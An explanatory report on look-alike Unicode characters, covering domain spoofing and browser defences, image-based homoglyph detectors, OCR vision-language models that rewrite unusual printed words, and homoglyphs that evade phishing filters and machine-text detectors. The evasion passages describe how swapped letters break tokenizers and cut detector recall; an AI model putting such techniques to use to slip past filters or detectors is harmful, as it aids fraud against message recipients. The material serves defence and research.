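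Suzuki, Chiba and colleagues (2019), in *ShamFinder*, trace attacks with look-alike domain names to 2002, when Gabrilovich and Gontmakher registered one with the Cyrillic letters с and о. At the time, few programs could display such names. By December 2017 there were about 7.5 million registered internationalized domain names (IDNs), up from 2 million in 2009, and in May 2018 the cryptocurrency exchange Binance reported an attack that used a look-alike of its domain. Look-alike domains can also deceive people in email. *Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails* (2026) notes that many email programs show a sender's domain in its decoded form, and an attacker who owns the look-alike domain can put any name in front of the @ sign.

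### Comparing skeletons

The standard way to find look-alikes is to convert every name to a common form and compare the results. The Unicode Consortium calls this form a skeleton. Its data file assigns each confusable character a prototype, one or more characters that stand for everything with that shape. For text that runs from left to right, the conversion has four steps:

1. Split accented letters into a base letter and a separate accent.
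2. Delete characters that are normally invisible.
3. Replace each character with its prototype.
4. Repeat the first step, because the replacements may have introduced new accented letters.

Take "miсrоsоft" with a Cyrillic с and two Cyrillic о's. It contains no accents or invisible characters, so the first two steps change nothing. The third replaces the Cyrillic letters with the Latin c and o. It also replaces the m with "rn", because those two letters run together in many typefaces. The real name goes through the same conversion:

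| Name | Skeleton |
|---|---|
| microsoft (all Latin) | rnicrosoft |
| miсrоsоft (Cyrillic с and о) | rnicrosoft |
| rnicrosoft (all Latin, starting with r and n) | rnicrosoft |

The three skeletons match, so the names are confusable. A skeleton is used only for comparison and can look odd even for legitimate names. In a 2018 test file from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, the skeleton of wmhtb.com is "wrnhtb.corn".

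Skeletons speed up large comparisons because a program can compute them once for all protected names and then look up each new name's skeleton, instead of comparing the new name with every protected one. The list is long. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) reports 1,861 entries whose targets are basic Latin letters, digits or symbols.

The drawback of a skeleton is that it gives only a yes or no answer. Sharing a prototype is also transitive, so if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Visual resemblance isn't transitive, because small differences can add up along a chain. The Unicode Consortium accepts that the test will sometimes flag too much, because a graded measure would need more computation and more detailed data.

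Shapes also vary between typefaces. In *250,000 confusable pairs. 102 that matter for domain names*, the blogger paultendo compared characters across 245 fonts. The Latin and Cyrillic o were identical in 44 of the 61 comparable fonts, but the Latin n and Cyrillic п were identical in only 3 of 60. Unicode's list simply treats both pairs as confusable. The work has not been peer reviewed, but the difference is easy to see on a screen. A bug report to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, titled *IDN Phishing using whole-script confusables on Windows and Linux*, describes a false address that looked identical to the real one on Windows and Linux but slightly different on a Mac.

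### What browsers and registries do

Chromium's *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) in Google Chrome* lists tests for each dot-separated part of a domain name. If a part fails any test, Chrome shows it in Punycode. Latin, Cyrillic and Greek letters may not appear together, which catches "pаypаl" with Cyrillic a's. Basic Latin letters may appear with Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters, since ordinary names in those languages mix them.

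A name written entirely in Cyrillic passes this test, as does "аррӏе", five Cyrillic letters that look like "apple". Chrome therefore also checks whether every letter in the name looks like a letter in another alphabet. If so, the ending determines how Chrome displays the name. It shows аррӏе.com in Punycode because .com isn't a Cyrillic ending or one with many Cyrillic names, but it would allow the Cyrillic form with .ru. The ending provides context, much as neighbouring letters do in a printed word.

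Another test removes accents and then compares the name's skeleton with those of popular domains, so googlé.com also appears in Punycode. Chromium's *Add checks against spoofing attempt at top domains* introduced this test with a list of 10,000 domains and some extra mappings, such as п to n, that Unicode's list lacked. The whole display check then took about 5.5 millionths of a second per name, up from about 3.3.

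Punycode can't expose rnicrosoft.com because the name already consists of basic Latin letters. As a second defence, Chrome shows a full-page warning if a site's skeleton matches that of one of the 500 most popular domains or a site the user has recently engged with. Chrome doesn't show the warning for sites the user already visits fairly often. This avoids interrupting people on sites they know, but it would also exempt a fraudulent site that someone had used for a while.

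Mozilla once acknowledged in its *IDN Display Algorithm* that Firefox would show an all-Cyrillic "ѕсоре" that looks like "scope", but argued that only registries, the organisations that run endings such as .com, could check names properly. The code of Firefox 147, released in 2026, includes a check for such names. Mozilla's *nsIDNService.cpp* lists 28 Cyrillic letters that resemble Latin ones. The program marks a name as a look-alike only if every Cyrillic letter in it is on the list. It makes an exception for names whose ending is written in Cyrillic or is one of eight associated with Cyrillic, such as .ru or .ua.

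Applied to ordinary Russian words, this rule allows москва.com (Moscow) because the letter в is not on the list. But all four letters of курс (course) are on it, so Firefox marks курс.com as a look-alike, although "kypc" isn't an English word or a well-known company. Firefox checks only whether the letters have Latin doubles, not whether the name imitates an existing one. Such cases raise a concern expressed in Mozilla's earlier policy, that browsers should not treat other alphabets as second-class.

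Domain registries can block a lookalike name before anyone sees it. The Unicode Consortium describes a format for registry rules in which two characters can be "blocked" variants of each other, so that whichever name is registered first prevents anyone from registering the other. The rules don't cover every resemblance. paultendo found that the Georgian letter ი, which resembles an o in a few fonts, had no blocked variants in the Georgian rules and was also missing from version 17 of Unicode's list. The rules for Arabic and Devanagari deliberately leave out resemblances between a digit in one script and a letter in another, such as a zero and a Latin o, to keep the tables manageable.

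Such filters still remove most of the danger. Of the nearly 250,000 similar pairs that paultendo found, 3,039 joined characters from different scripts that were both recommended for use in names. Only 102 of those 3,039 pairs were very similar. Fourteen Latin letters had a recommended Cyrillic lookalike, enough to write "scope", "copy" or "easy" entirely in Cyrillic.

### Detectors that find look-alikes from images

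People maintain Unicode's list of look-alike characters by hand, so it misses pairs that nobody has reported. Several research groups have built detectors that use the characters' shapes instead. For the simplest, Suzuki and colleagues drew each character in a single font and measured how similar the images were, without training a network. Their database, SimChar, has 13,208 pairs of characters. It includes only 127 of the 627 pairs in Unicode's list that domain names could use, but it adds 316 look-alikes of basic Latin characters, so the researchers combined the two.

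Their program, ShamFinder, compares each registered IDN with popular names of the same length. It goes through the two names letter by letter and accepts a difference only if the database lists that pair, so it can show the user which letter was substituted. It also works for Chinese and Japanese, where the character 工 in "工業大学" (institute of technology) looks like the Japanese syllable エ. But because it requires equal lengths, it can't match "rnicrosoft" with "microsoft", whereas comparing skeletons can.

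Woodbridge, Anderson and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Homoglyph Attacks with a Siamese Neural Network*, compared pictures of whole names. One of their targets was malware named "svch0st.exe" to pass for the Windows program "svchost.exe". A Siamese network runs two images through the same neural network and compares the resulting lists of numbers. Yang and colleagues compared characters in a similar way to match damaged company names, but here a close match is a reason for suspicion. Counting edits ignores resemblance here too. *GlyphNet* (2023) gives the example of "go0gle.com", which is one edit away from "google.com", so the count is little help in detecting the fake.

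Deng, Linsky and Wright (2020), in *Weaponizing Unicodes with Deep Learning*, looked for unknown homoglyphs across 116,294 characters. Training on known homoglyphs would have made it harder to judge whether the network had learned to find new ones, so they relied on most characters having no look-alike. Each training example had three images: a character, the same character in another rendering, and a different character chosen at random. The network learned to place the first two closer together than the first and third. Some of the random pairs must have been real homoglyphs, but too few to spoil the training.

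The network reached an average precision of 0.97 on pairs of characters. This score measures how well a ranking puts true pairs ahead of false ones, and 1 is perfect. The paper reports two scores, 0.75 and 0.79, for an older method based on file compression. With a fixed cut-off, the network classified 91% of the pairs correctly and the older method 64%.

Sorting characters into complete groups of look-alikes was harder. Deng and colleagues matched each of 1,313 groups from Unicode's list with the most similar group their model formed. They then divided the number of characters the two groups shared by the total number of distinct characters across both. The average was 0.592, compared with 0.430 for a simple baseline. The model also proposed 8,452 new homoglyphs, but after inspecting a random sample, the researchers judged only that some were likely to be real.

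Despite its high score on pairs, the detector may suggest too many false matches for a blocklist. The 116,294 characters form about 6.8 billion pairs, almost all of them dissimilar. If the detector wrongly flagged one dissimilar pair in a million, it would produce about 6,800 false matches.

### Which of the two names is the impostor

Even a perfect similarity score can't show which of two lookalike names is the fake. Comparing "paypal" with "pаypаl", which is spelled with the Cyrillic "а", gives the same score as comparing them in the opposite order. A detector needs information from outside the pair to decide which name to warn about, and any such information can lead to the wrong choice.

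Chrome and ShamFinder treat a domain name on a list of popular sites as genuine and its lookalike as the imitation. This is usually right for a large company, but a local bank or a small shop isn't on the list. A person's browsing history can help if they have visited the bank's site before, but not on their first visit.

Mixed alphabets are stronger evidence of spoofing, because few legitimate domain names combine Latin and Cyrillic letters. Checking for them also doesn't require a list of protected names. But mixing scripts is normal in Japanese, and an attacker can avoid it by choosing a word like "scope" that can be spelled entirely with Cyrillic look-alikes.

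Registration data can show which name came first and who owns it. An imitation usually appears after the name it imitates, but a speculator may register a lookalike before the company thinks of it, and a registry that blocks later variants then shuts out the company. Two similar names may also have the same owner, because companies register lookalikes of their own names to keep them away from attackers. Chromium treats a permanent or temporary redirect from the lookalike to the main site as safe. Such a redirect takes the user to the right place, though it doesn't prove that the two names have the same owner.

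A password manager stores the exact domain along with the password and fills the password in only on that domain, even if a Cyrillic "а" makes another domain look the same to the user.

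## When a text-reading model trusts language more than the page

In most of the OCR systems described so far, one program recognises the shapes and another may then correct the text. If the correction is wrong, a person can still compare it with the first reading. Many newer systems instead use a single vision-language model (VLM) to turn the page image directly into finished text. VLMs read ordinary text very well, but they sometimes replace a clearly printed unusual word with a common one. For example, a VLM will often transcribe the misspelling "prbolem" as "problem" (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026, *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*).

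### One network for shapes and language

A VLM consists of a vision encoder and a language model. The encoder divides the page image into small patches and converts them into lists of numbers called visual tokens. The language model then writes the transcription one text token at a time, where a text token is usually a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

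p(next token | image, text so far)

A text-reading model typically outputs the most probable token, adds it to the text and repeats. Each choice therefore depends on both the image and the words already written.

The noisy-channel rule from the section on printed characters treats the shape evidence and the language prior as separate factors. A VLM learns one probability that combines them, so it has no separate prior to weaken. The rule still helps explain when the prior will outweigh the shape evidence. Suppose a page reads "has ayreadl", with the l and y of "already" swapped, and the prior probability after "has" is 1 in 100 for "already" and 1 in a billion for "ayreadl". The model should output "ayreadl" only if the image is more than 10 million times as probable given that string as given "already".

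The two strings differ in two positions. On a sharp scan, each of these letters might favour the printed string by a factor of 10,000, or 100 million combined, and the model copies the page correctly. On a blurred scan, the factor might be only 1,000 per letter, or 1 million combined, and the model writes "already".

Traditional recognisers such as the open-source programs Tesseract and Kraken also use neural networks, but they don't generate each piece of text from the pieces before it. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues point out in *Reading or Guessing?* (2026) that this ties the length and alphabet of the output more closely to the page. These networks can still learn which letters tend to occur together, so they may also have a weak language prior.

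### Taking the language away from DeepSeek-OCR

DeepSeek-OCR, a vision-language model, can compress a page into 64 to 400 visual tokens. DeepSeek reported 97% precision on pages with fewer than ten text tokens per visual token, and about 60% at twenty per visual token. With so few visual tokens, the language model might be predicting much of the text rather than reading it. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* by making the text harder to predict.

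The researchers rendered the text of 112 English pages as clean images. In one version they replaced important words with absurd ones, such as "breadflutter" for "butterfly". In others they either swapped two letters or shuffled all the letters in 5% or 10% of the words. The last version contained only random mixed-case strings of 2 to 10 letters. The model's tiny, small and base modes use progressively more visual tokens.

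| Text on the page | Precision, tiny | Precision, small | Precision, base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.0% | 95.2% | 97.9% |
| Absurd words | 76.8% | 91.6% | 97.3% |
| Two letters swapped in 10% of words | 78.1% | 88.1% | 93.8% |
| Letters shuffled in 10% of words | 76.7% | 86.6% | 94.0% |
| Random letters | 19.8% | 42.1% | 61.7% |

Absurd words lower the tiny mode's score by 11 points but the base mode's by less than one. The noisy-channel rule would suggest this result, since a model relies less on prediction when it gets more visual information from the page.

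On a page with swapped letters, the model turned "has ayreadl" into "has already", which at least restores the original word. On a page with shuffled letters, it turned "it won't all be eepetadr here" into "I won't be all expected here". The original word was "repeated", so "expected" is neither on the page nor in the original.

Liang and colleagues conclude that most of the accuracy in the compressed modes comes from language rather than vision. The results on random text don't fully support this. The model transcribed the string "EYuoV" as "E'vuol", which is wrong but still follows the printed letters. Random capitals also make the task harder, because a capital C or V differs from its lowercase form mainly in size, and random text lacks the context that usually shows which to expect.

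PaddleOCR-v5, which separates visual recognition from language, could still read most of the random text. It scored 89.5%, compared with 94.4% on the ordinary text. Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a general-purpose vision-language model, fell from 98.1% on the ordinary text to 46.9% on the random text.

Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to separating the two jobs, but only one of the two separated systems they compared worked. The other, MinerU, scored below 10% on both texts because it mistook the whole page for a single text box. The single-model systems also varied widely. MonkeyOCR 3B fell only from 97.4% to 80.0%, so training or other design choices must matter too.

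### Which altered words a model rewrites

In a less extreme test, Lee and colleagues altered about 5% of the characters on 1,455 sharply printed pages in English, Chinese and Korean, and gave the pages to 15 systems. They measured the word error rate, which is like the character error rate (CER) but counts whole words. On English pages, the alterations raised the rate by at most 0.72 percentage points for two traditional systems and by up to 6.9 points for the general-purpose VLMs.

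In some of the added errors, the system had restored the original word. This accounted for 59% of the errors that olmOCR-2, a VLM specialised in documents, made on scrambled words. The traditional systems made no errors of this kind. Neither did Google's Gemini-3-Flash, whose word error rate rose by at most 0.23 points, so a general-purpose VLM can transcribe unusual text without rewriting it.

The alterations also caused errors in the words around them. Qwen3-VL-4B misread 0.40% of the words on unaltered pages. When Lee and colleagues scrambled some of the words, it misread 2.93% of the unscrambled words.

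To find out when a model's expectations about language override the printed text, the researchers highlighted one word on each of 500 pages and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read it. The model gave the original word instead of the altered one in 4.9% of cases when they had scrambled the word and in 6.0% when they had substituted similar-looking letters. It never did so when they had replaced the letters at random, because a random string doesn't resemble any particular word.

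The model was most likely to wrongly restore short words. It did so for 8% to 10% of scrambled words with four to six letters, but for none with eight or more. The scrambling kept the first and last letters in place, so in a four-letter word only the middle two could move.

The researchers also compared the numbers that the network's last layer computed for each scrambled word with those for the original. Of the 20 words the model restored, 19 were in the quarter where these numbers had changed least. The network gave more weight to the image of a scrambled word than to that of the original, so it had apparently detected the change. In the terms of this report, it made an invariance error on a near-identical pair. The evidence comes from one model and only 20 restored words, so other models may behave differently.

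### Greek and Arabic editions

Karamolegkou and colleagues compared five VLMs with Kraken and Tesseract on two less common cases, using 90 pages from printed editions of Ancient Greek texts and 140 from Arabic ones. Neither type of system was consistently more accurate. Kraken, whose training material included similar books, had a median CER of 4.1% on Greek, the same as the best VLM, and 3.1% on Arabic, where the best VLM had 10.5%. Tesseract, trained mainly on modern or artificial print, did worse than most of the VLMs on Greek and all of them on Arabic.

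The VLMs' mistakes were harder to notice. In Arabic, 44.5% of their misreadings were real words, which a spelling check would miss, compared with 21.9% for Kraken and 34.3% for Tesseract. VLMs also sometimes got stuck repeating a word, which neither traditional system did. In one VLM, LightOnOCR-1B, 49 such lines had an average CER of almost 6,900%, because every extra word counts as an insertion.

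For a controlled test, the researchers printed new pages with increasingly altered text. At the highest degree of alteration, they shuffled either the words in each sentence or all the letters in a sentence across its words, keeping the word lengths. The correct transcription was the altered text. The table gives the median rise in character error rate (CER), in percentage points, from the least affected system to the most affected.

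| Change to the text | Five VLMs | Two traditional systems |
|---|---|---|
| Greek, letters mixed | 12.6 to 42.5 | 2.8 to 6.1 |
| Arabic, letters mixed | 10.6 to 26.2 | 2.5 to 5.7 |
| Greek, words reordered | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.0 to 0.1 |
| Arabic, words reordered | 0.0 to 1.7 | −0.4 to 0.0 |

Mixing the letters hurt every VLM more than it hurt either traditional system, in both languages. Reordering the words had little effect, so these models seem to rely more on which letters form a word than on which words form a sentence.

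Rewriting may not explain the whole rise, however. Karamolegkou and colleagues caution that VLMs may be more sensitive to unfamiliar letter sequences. A common word may need only one text token, while a random string of the same length usually needs several rare ones, and each token is another chance for the model to make a mistake. The CER alone can't separate these errors from cases where the model replaced the printed letters with something more plausible.

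### Measuring how much the image contributed

To separate them, the researchers measured how much each output token depended on the image. They ran the model on its own transcription with and without the page image and calculated the image gain:

gain(t) = log p(t | image, prompt) − log p(t | prompt)

The token's probabilities with and without the image both depend on the text the model has already written. If a token's probability is 0.9 with the image and 0.3 without it, the gain is ln(0.9/0.3), or about 1.10. If the probability without the image is 0.8, the gain is only about 0.12, because the model would probably have written the same token without seeing the page.

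A correct word can also have a low gain if it is easy to predict, so a low gain alone doesn't indicate an error. The researchers therefore compared errors in which the model replaced a whole word with errors in which it misread a small detail, such as an accent. If whole-word errors come from the language prior, they should have the lower gain.

In Greek, only one of the three models the researchers could test, olmOCR-2-7B, had a lower gain for whole-word errors than for small misreadings on the same page. The difference was 0.31. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the gain was 0.68 higher for whole-word errors, so that model was using the image even when it wrote the wrong word. Qwen3-VL-2B showed no clear difference. In Arabic, all three models had a lower median gain for whole-word errors, but the researchers present this as a description, not a tested result.

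Homoglyphs had the highest gains in Greek, where replacing a Greek letter with a Latin one had a median gain of 4.1 to 5.7, depending on the model. The image supported these errors because many Greek and Latin letters look alike. In Arabic, the gain for stray Latin letters was only 0.2 to 1.4, probably because Latin letters rarely resemble Arabic ones and the model produced them for other reasons. Two models can therefore make similar errors for different reasons, and strengthening the image's influence won't help when the image misled the model.

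### Changing how the model chooses its words

Some remedies leave the trained model as it is and change how it selects tokens. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) runs the model twice, with the clean image and with a noisy copy, and combines the scores that it gives each token before it converts them to probabilities:

new score = (1 + α) × score with clean image − α × score with noisy image

Karamolegkou and colleagues set α to 1, so the new score is twice the clean-image score minus the noisy-image score. Suppose "already" and "ayreadl" are single tokens that score 5 and 4 with the clean image, and 5 and 1 with the noisy one. The new scores are 2 × 5 − 5 = 5 for "already" and 2 × 4 − 1 = 7 for "ayreadl", so the model now copies the page. The subtraction penalises words that remain likely when the image is poor, including correct words that are easy to predict.

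A related method, M3ID, removes the image in the second run. The weight of the subtraction grows as the transcription gets longer and reaches its limit of 0.5 after about 20 tokens.

The researchers also tried a script mask, which blocks tokens containing letters from other alphabets, and a text-only corrector, which rewrites the finished transcription without access to the page image. The next table shows the change in median CER in percentage points, with negative numbers meaning improvement. The researchers scored Greek by page and Arabic by line, so only the direction of the change is comparable between languages.

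| Language and model | VCD | M3ID | Script mask | Text-only correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek, Qwen3-VL-2B | +0.25 | −1.06 | +74.7 | −0.28 |
| Greek, Qwen3-VL-8B | +0.13 | −1.73 | +62.1 | −0.02 |
| Arabic, Qwen3-VL-2B | −2.95 | +7.76 | +0.09 | +0.87 |
| Arabic, Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.50 | +2.91 | +0.11 | +2.38 |

VCD helped in Arabic but made no reliable difference in Greek, while M3ID helped in Greek and did harm in Arabic. The script mask ruined the Greek transcriptions, possibly because it left Qwen3-VL-2B only 769 usable tokens for Greek, compared with 4,197 for Arabic. But DeepSeek-OCR showed the opposite pattern, with a rise of 12 points in Greek and 79 in Arabic, although its Arabic mask kept nearly the same share of the vocabulary as the other models' masks.

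Text-only correction improved four of the seven systems in Greek and worsened six of the seven in Arabic. It did the most damage to Kraken's Arabic text, where it added 4.5 points to a median CER of about 3%. As in the competition on historical newspapers, a corrector can easily do more harm than good when the transcription already has few errors. These results don't show which remedy would work for a third script, so a library would need to test it on that script first.

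### Training the encoder to redraw the page

Another approach is to give the language model better visual evidence. If an encoder learns only from how well the language model reproduces the text, it has little reason to preserve the strokes of a predictable word. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MonkeyOCRv2*, added a second task that requires these details. During training, another network has to redraw the page from the visual tokens. The total error that training reduces is

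text error + λ × average squared difference between the original and redrawn pixels

with λ set to 1. After training, the researchers discard the network that redraws the page and keep the encoder.

They tested the encoder by lowering the image resolution from 1,288 to 448, on both ordinary text and text with scrambled characters. The accuracy at the lowest resolution was:

| Training | Ordinary text | Scrambled text | Gap |
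|---|---|---|---|
| Without redrawing | 84.7% | 55.4% | 29.3 points |
| With redrawing | 87.4% | 72.1% | 15.3 points |

At full resolution, the version without redrawing read 99.7% of the scrambled text correctly, so the scrambling alone did not cause the errors. The model needed language mainly when the letters became hard to see. Liu and colleagues warn that scrambled text is unfamiliar to the model, so the gap is only a rough measure of its reliance on language. Comparing two versions of the same model reduces this concern, since both read the same unfamiliar text.

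Redrawing helped much less when the language prior conflicted with legible print. CHAOS-Bench, a test introduced in *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026), turns a few words on each page of an academic paper into meaningless ones and measures the share that a model transcribes as printed. In Liu and colleagues' results, redrawing raised that share from 12.1% to 14.7%. Their larger model had the best result in the comparison, 17.9%, but still lost more than four-fifths of the altered words. Each altered word differed from a real one by a single character, which may make models especially likely to substitute the real word.

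Further training can target this conflict. *Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that two small Qwen models scored 8.45 and 3.82 points higher on CHAOS-Bench with its method than with a standard form of reinforcement learning. Their performance on ordinary documents stayed about the same.

### When a prior repairs and when it invents

A language prior repairs a damaged word correctly when the word was an ordinary one and the surviving letters leave only one likely candidate. If the page really says "ayreadl", the same prior introduces an error by changing it to "already". Someone searching an archive may prefer "already", but a court or the editor of a historical letter needs the spelling on the page.

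The prior can also produce text that isn't on the page when the image contains too little information. Liang and colleagues printed increasingly long parts of a story in a single image. At 2,500 text tokens, DeepSeek-OCR's base mode made small errors, such as changing "Xingfu Road" to "Yingxiu Road". At 3,000 tokens, its transcription of a story about an old phonograph began "The growth of the Internet has run like a sawmilling machine". Fading and damage can cause a similar loss of information in old documents. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical documents from Uruguay, warns that scores on clean modern pages may partly reflect how predictable the language is, and that relying on this predictability may become a liability on badly degraded pages.

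The choice of system therefore depends on how much of the text is unpredictable. In Liang and colleagues' results, Qwen2.5-VL 7B beat PaddleOCR-v5 by 3.7 points on ordinary text but trailed it by 42.7 points on random text. If these differences also held on mixed pages, PaddleOCR-v5 would be more accurate overall once random strings made up roughly 8% of the text. The threshold should be lower for an invoice or a parts list, because an error in a part number usually does more harm than one in an ordinary word.

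## Look-alike letters in phishing messages and text detectors

An email filter receives the code points of a message but no picture of it, whereas the vision-language models in the previous section receive a picture and have to work out the letters. If a fraudster writes "bitсoin" with a Cyrillic с, the victim reads an ordinary word, but the filter receives a string that may never have occurred in its training data, and it may make a sensitivity error by letting the message through.

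### How one letter breaks up a word

Most text classifiers first split text into tokens, the same kind of chunks that language models generate. A common method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in the training text. The tokenizer, the program that splits the text, then applies the same joins in the same order to new text.

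Suppose a tokenizer that has learned only six joins processes the word "account". In the right-hand column, a Cyrillic о (U+043E) replaces the Latin o (U+006F).

| Join | Latin o | Cyrillic о |
|---|---|---|
| Start | a · c · c · o · u · n · t | a · c · c · о · u · n · t |
| o + u | a · c · c · ou · n · t | no match |
| n + t | a · c · c · ou · nt | a · c · c · о · u · nt |
| a + c | ac · c · ou · nt | ac · c · о · u · nt |
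| ou + nt | ac · c · ount | no match |
| c + ount | ac · count | no match |
| ac + count | account | no match |

The normal word becomes one token and the altered word becomes five. A single foreign letter blocks four of the six joins because later joins need the results of earlier ones.

Real tokenizers have learned tens of thousands of joins. They differ in how they handle a character that is missing from their vocabulary. Some replace the whole word with an "unknown" marker. Others fall back on the bytes that store the character, which are D0 BE for the Cyrillic o, compared with 6F for the Latin one. In both cases the classifier no longer receives the token for "account". It learned a list of numbers for that token from many messages, but those messages rarely or never contained these five fragments in a row.

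Suppose a simple filter starts from −3, adds a weight for each suspicious word, and converts the total into a probability of fraud with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−total)). The word "bitcoin" adds 2, "wallet" adds 1.5 and "recording" adds 1. A message with all three words has a total of 1.5 and a probability of 0.82, so the filter blocks it. If look-alike letters hide "bitcoin" and "wallet" from the filter, the total drops to −2 and the probability to 0.12, so the filter lets the message through.

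The designer could also give odd tokens a positive weight, since few legitimate English messages contain a Cyrillic letter in the middle of a Latin word. The alteration would then raise the message's phishing score. A filter that restores the normal spelling before checking for these tokens loses this evidence.

### Identical text and merely readable text

*Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (Seth, Stureborg and colleagues, 2023) describes two earlier papers that shaped this research. VIPER (Eger and colleagues, 2019) replaces characters with similar-looking ones, including accented versions of the same letter. *Bad Characters* (Boucher and colleagues, 2022) uses invisible and near-identical characters, so the altered text looks the same on the screen as the original.

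Readers usually notice VIPER's changes but can still read the words, which is enough for a fraudster. Text has no accepted equivalent of the perturbation budget for images, and most papers assume that changing one or two characters does not make text harder to read.

To measure legibility, Seth and colleagues replaced some of the letters in 7,600 common English words and showed judges two altered versions of each word side by side, without the original. The judges chose the more legible version or answered that both or neither could be read. In the test set, at least two of three judges agreed on 92.7% of the pairs. The amount of change predicted legibility poorly. A simple model that used only the number of letters changed and how far each replacement was from its original agreed with the researchers' assessment 56.7% of the time.

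The best of their neural networks took images of the words as input and reached an F1 score of 0.91. F1 combines the share of legible words that a model finds with the share of its "legible" answers that are right. ByT5, the byte-based language model behind the Uzbek corrector described earlier, reached 0.89 without any images. Seth and colleagues suggest that it had learned some visual resemblances from web text, where people write 0 and O in the same places. A model that works from code points can therefore still learn something about shape if its training text contains enough swapped look-alikes.

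### Detectors of machine-written text

Researchers have measured the effect of look-alike letters most thoroughly on programs that estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which nine teams submitted 23 detectors. The test material came from RAID, a collection of over 10 million documents covering 11 language models, eight kinds of writing and 11 kinds of alteration. The organisers set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of human texts, then counted how many machine-written texts it caught.

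On unaltered text, the detectors caught 69.5% on average. Homoglyphs lowered the average to 49.2%, more than any other alteration, with paraphrasing next at 60.6%. The teams knew about the attack in advance and had the code that produced it.

The average covers detectors that behaved very differently:

| Detector | Unaltered text | Homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|
| Leidos v1.0.2 | 99.3% | 97.3% |
| Pangram | 99.3% | 91.9% |
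| MOSAIC-5 | 74.5% | 90.2% |
| Binoculars (an existing detector, for comparison) | 79.0% | 37.7% |
| L3-60 Zero-shot | 57.1% | 3.0% |

L3-60 Zero-shot had not trained on RAID and did not clean its input. Pangram normalised all incoming text and also trained on the contest examples it found hardest. Leidos trained four versions of a small network on the contest data. They differed only in whether they gave rare classes extra weight and whether they chose between two labels or several, yet their scores on homoglyphs ranged from 86.1% to 97.3%, which suggests some caution about small differences between systems.

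MOSAIC-5, which combines several language models without training on labelled examples, caught more machine-written text after look-alike letters were swapped in than before. The strange letters may have pushed its scores over the threshold.

So a detector can withstand the attack if it is prepared for it, but otherwise struggles. The contest also favoured the defenders, since the test used the same attacks as the training data. Dugan and colleagues add that some human and machine texts differed in trivial ways, such as numbered steps in the machine-written recipes. These clues may have made detection easier than elsewhere.

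*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (Creanga and Dinu, 2026) is a newer test of a single detector, a fine-tuned version of the language network RoBERTa. Replacing a fifth of the characters lowered its detection rate from 100% to 59%, and replacing more made no further difference. The researchers' explanation matches the "account" example: the detector works with token numbers, and the look-alikes turn common tokens into rare or unknown ones.

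The starting figure of 100% overstates how well this detector works. At the same threshold, it also flagged 76.3% of formal texts written by people, such as abstracts of scientific papers. After the alteration, it flagged machine-written text less often than those human texts. A much stricter threshold removed the false alarms, but the detector then caught only 1.2% of the machine texts. The 59% is also not comparable with the contest's 49.2%, because the contest allowed only 5% false alarms.

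Creanga and Dinu tried a second kind of detector, which compares the sequence of events in a text, using verbs to represent the events. They expected it to tolerate strange letters. With 30% of the characters replaced, the program still extracted verbs from about 95% of the texts, but the overlap with the original verbs was only 30%. Nothing in the output showed that the verbs were wrong. The detector was barely better than chance even on the kind of text it handled best, so the result mainly illustrates how an early error can pass unnoticed through later steps.

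### Replacing look-alikes from a table

The simplest defence converts each look-alike to a standard letter before the tokenizer runs. In Creanga and Dinu's test, a widely used Unicode conversion called NFKC made no difference, and 41% of the altered texts still went undetected. NFKC merges variants of one character, such as the full-width "ａ" of Japanese typesetting and the ordinary "a". It does not change the Latin "a" or the Cyrillic "а", because Unicode treats them as separate letters. When the researchers added a table that maps common look-alikes to Latin letters, the share that went undetected fell to 2%.

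Unicode skeletons and the SimChar database, described in the section on domain names, work on the same principle. A table is fast, but it works only for the characters it lists. It also damages legitimate text in other alphabets, since it would turn the Cyrillic "ер" from the Uzbek example into the Latin "ep". A mail program can avoid this by using the converted text only for classification and showing the user the original.

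The drop from 41% to 2% came from a test with common look-alikes, which a table can cover, but fraudsters choose from a much wider range of characters.

### One character that stands for six letters

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *BitAbuse*, collected fraudsters' real writing from 262,258 messages that people posted between 2017 and 2022 on a website for reporting Bitcoin fraud. Many of these messages threaten to send a compromising video to the victim's contacts. The researchers found 26,591 English sentences with altered characters and worked out the intended spelling by hand. They also took 298,989 normal sentences from the same source and used VIPER to replace about 20% of the characters, for a total of 325,580 sentences.

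The real sentences contain 317 different replacement characters. The sentences fall into groups with about 8%, 33% or 67% of their characters altered. The lightest alteration mostly adds accents to vowels, the middle one uses Greek letters, and the heaviest mixes characters from many alphabets. The word "your" appears in 369 altered spellings across the whole collection.

A table gives one output for each character, but many of these characters can stand for several letters. A μ can replace u, m or p, and a σ can replace o, d or q. One character shaped like an alpha stands for a, o, u, d, g or q in different places. It shares a round bowl with all of these letters and has a stroke on the right like most of them. Readers don't need a closer match, because they can infer the letter from the rest of the word. This is the O and 0 problem from the section on printed characters, except that here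 someone created the ambiguity on purpose.

Lee and colleagues compared five ways of restoring the original text. The score is the share of words that come out exactly right:

| Method | Real messages | VIPER's alterations |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table (SimChar) | 55.2% | 33.7% |
| OCR on one character at a time | 65.3% | 31.8% |
| Spell checker | 89.1% | 71.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.7% | 50.3% |
| Character-level BERT | 99.8% | 95.3% |

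About 58% of the words in both sets contain an altered character, so a program that changed nothing should score around 42%. On VIPER's alterations, the lookup table and OCR scored lower than that, probably because they miscorrected words that were already right.

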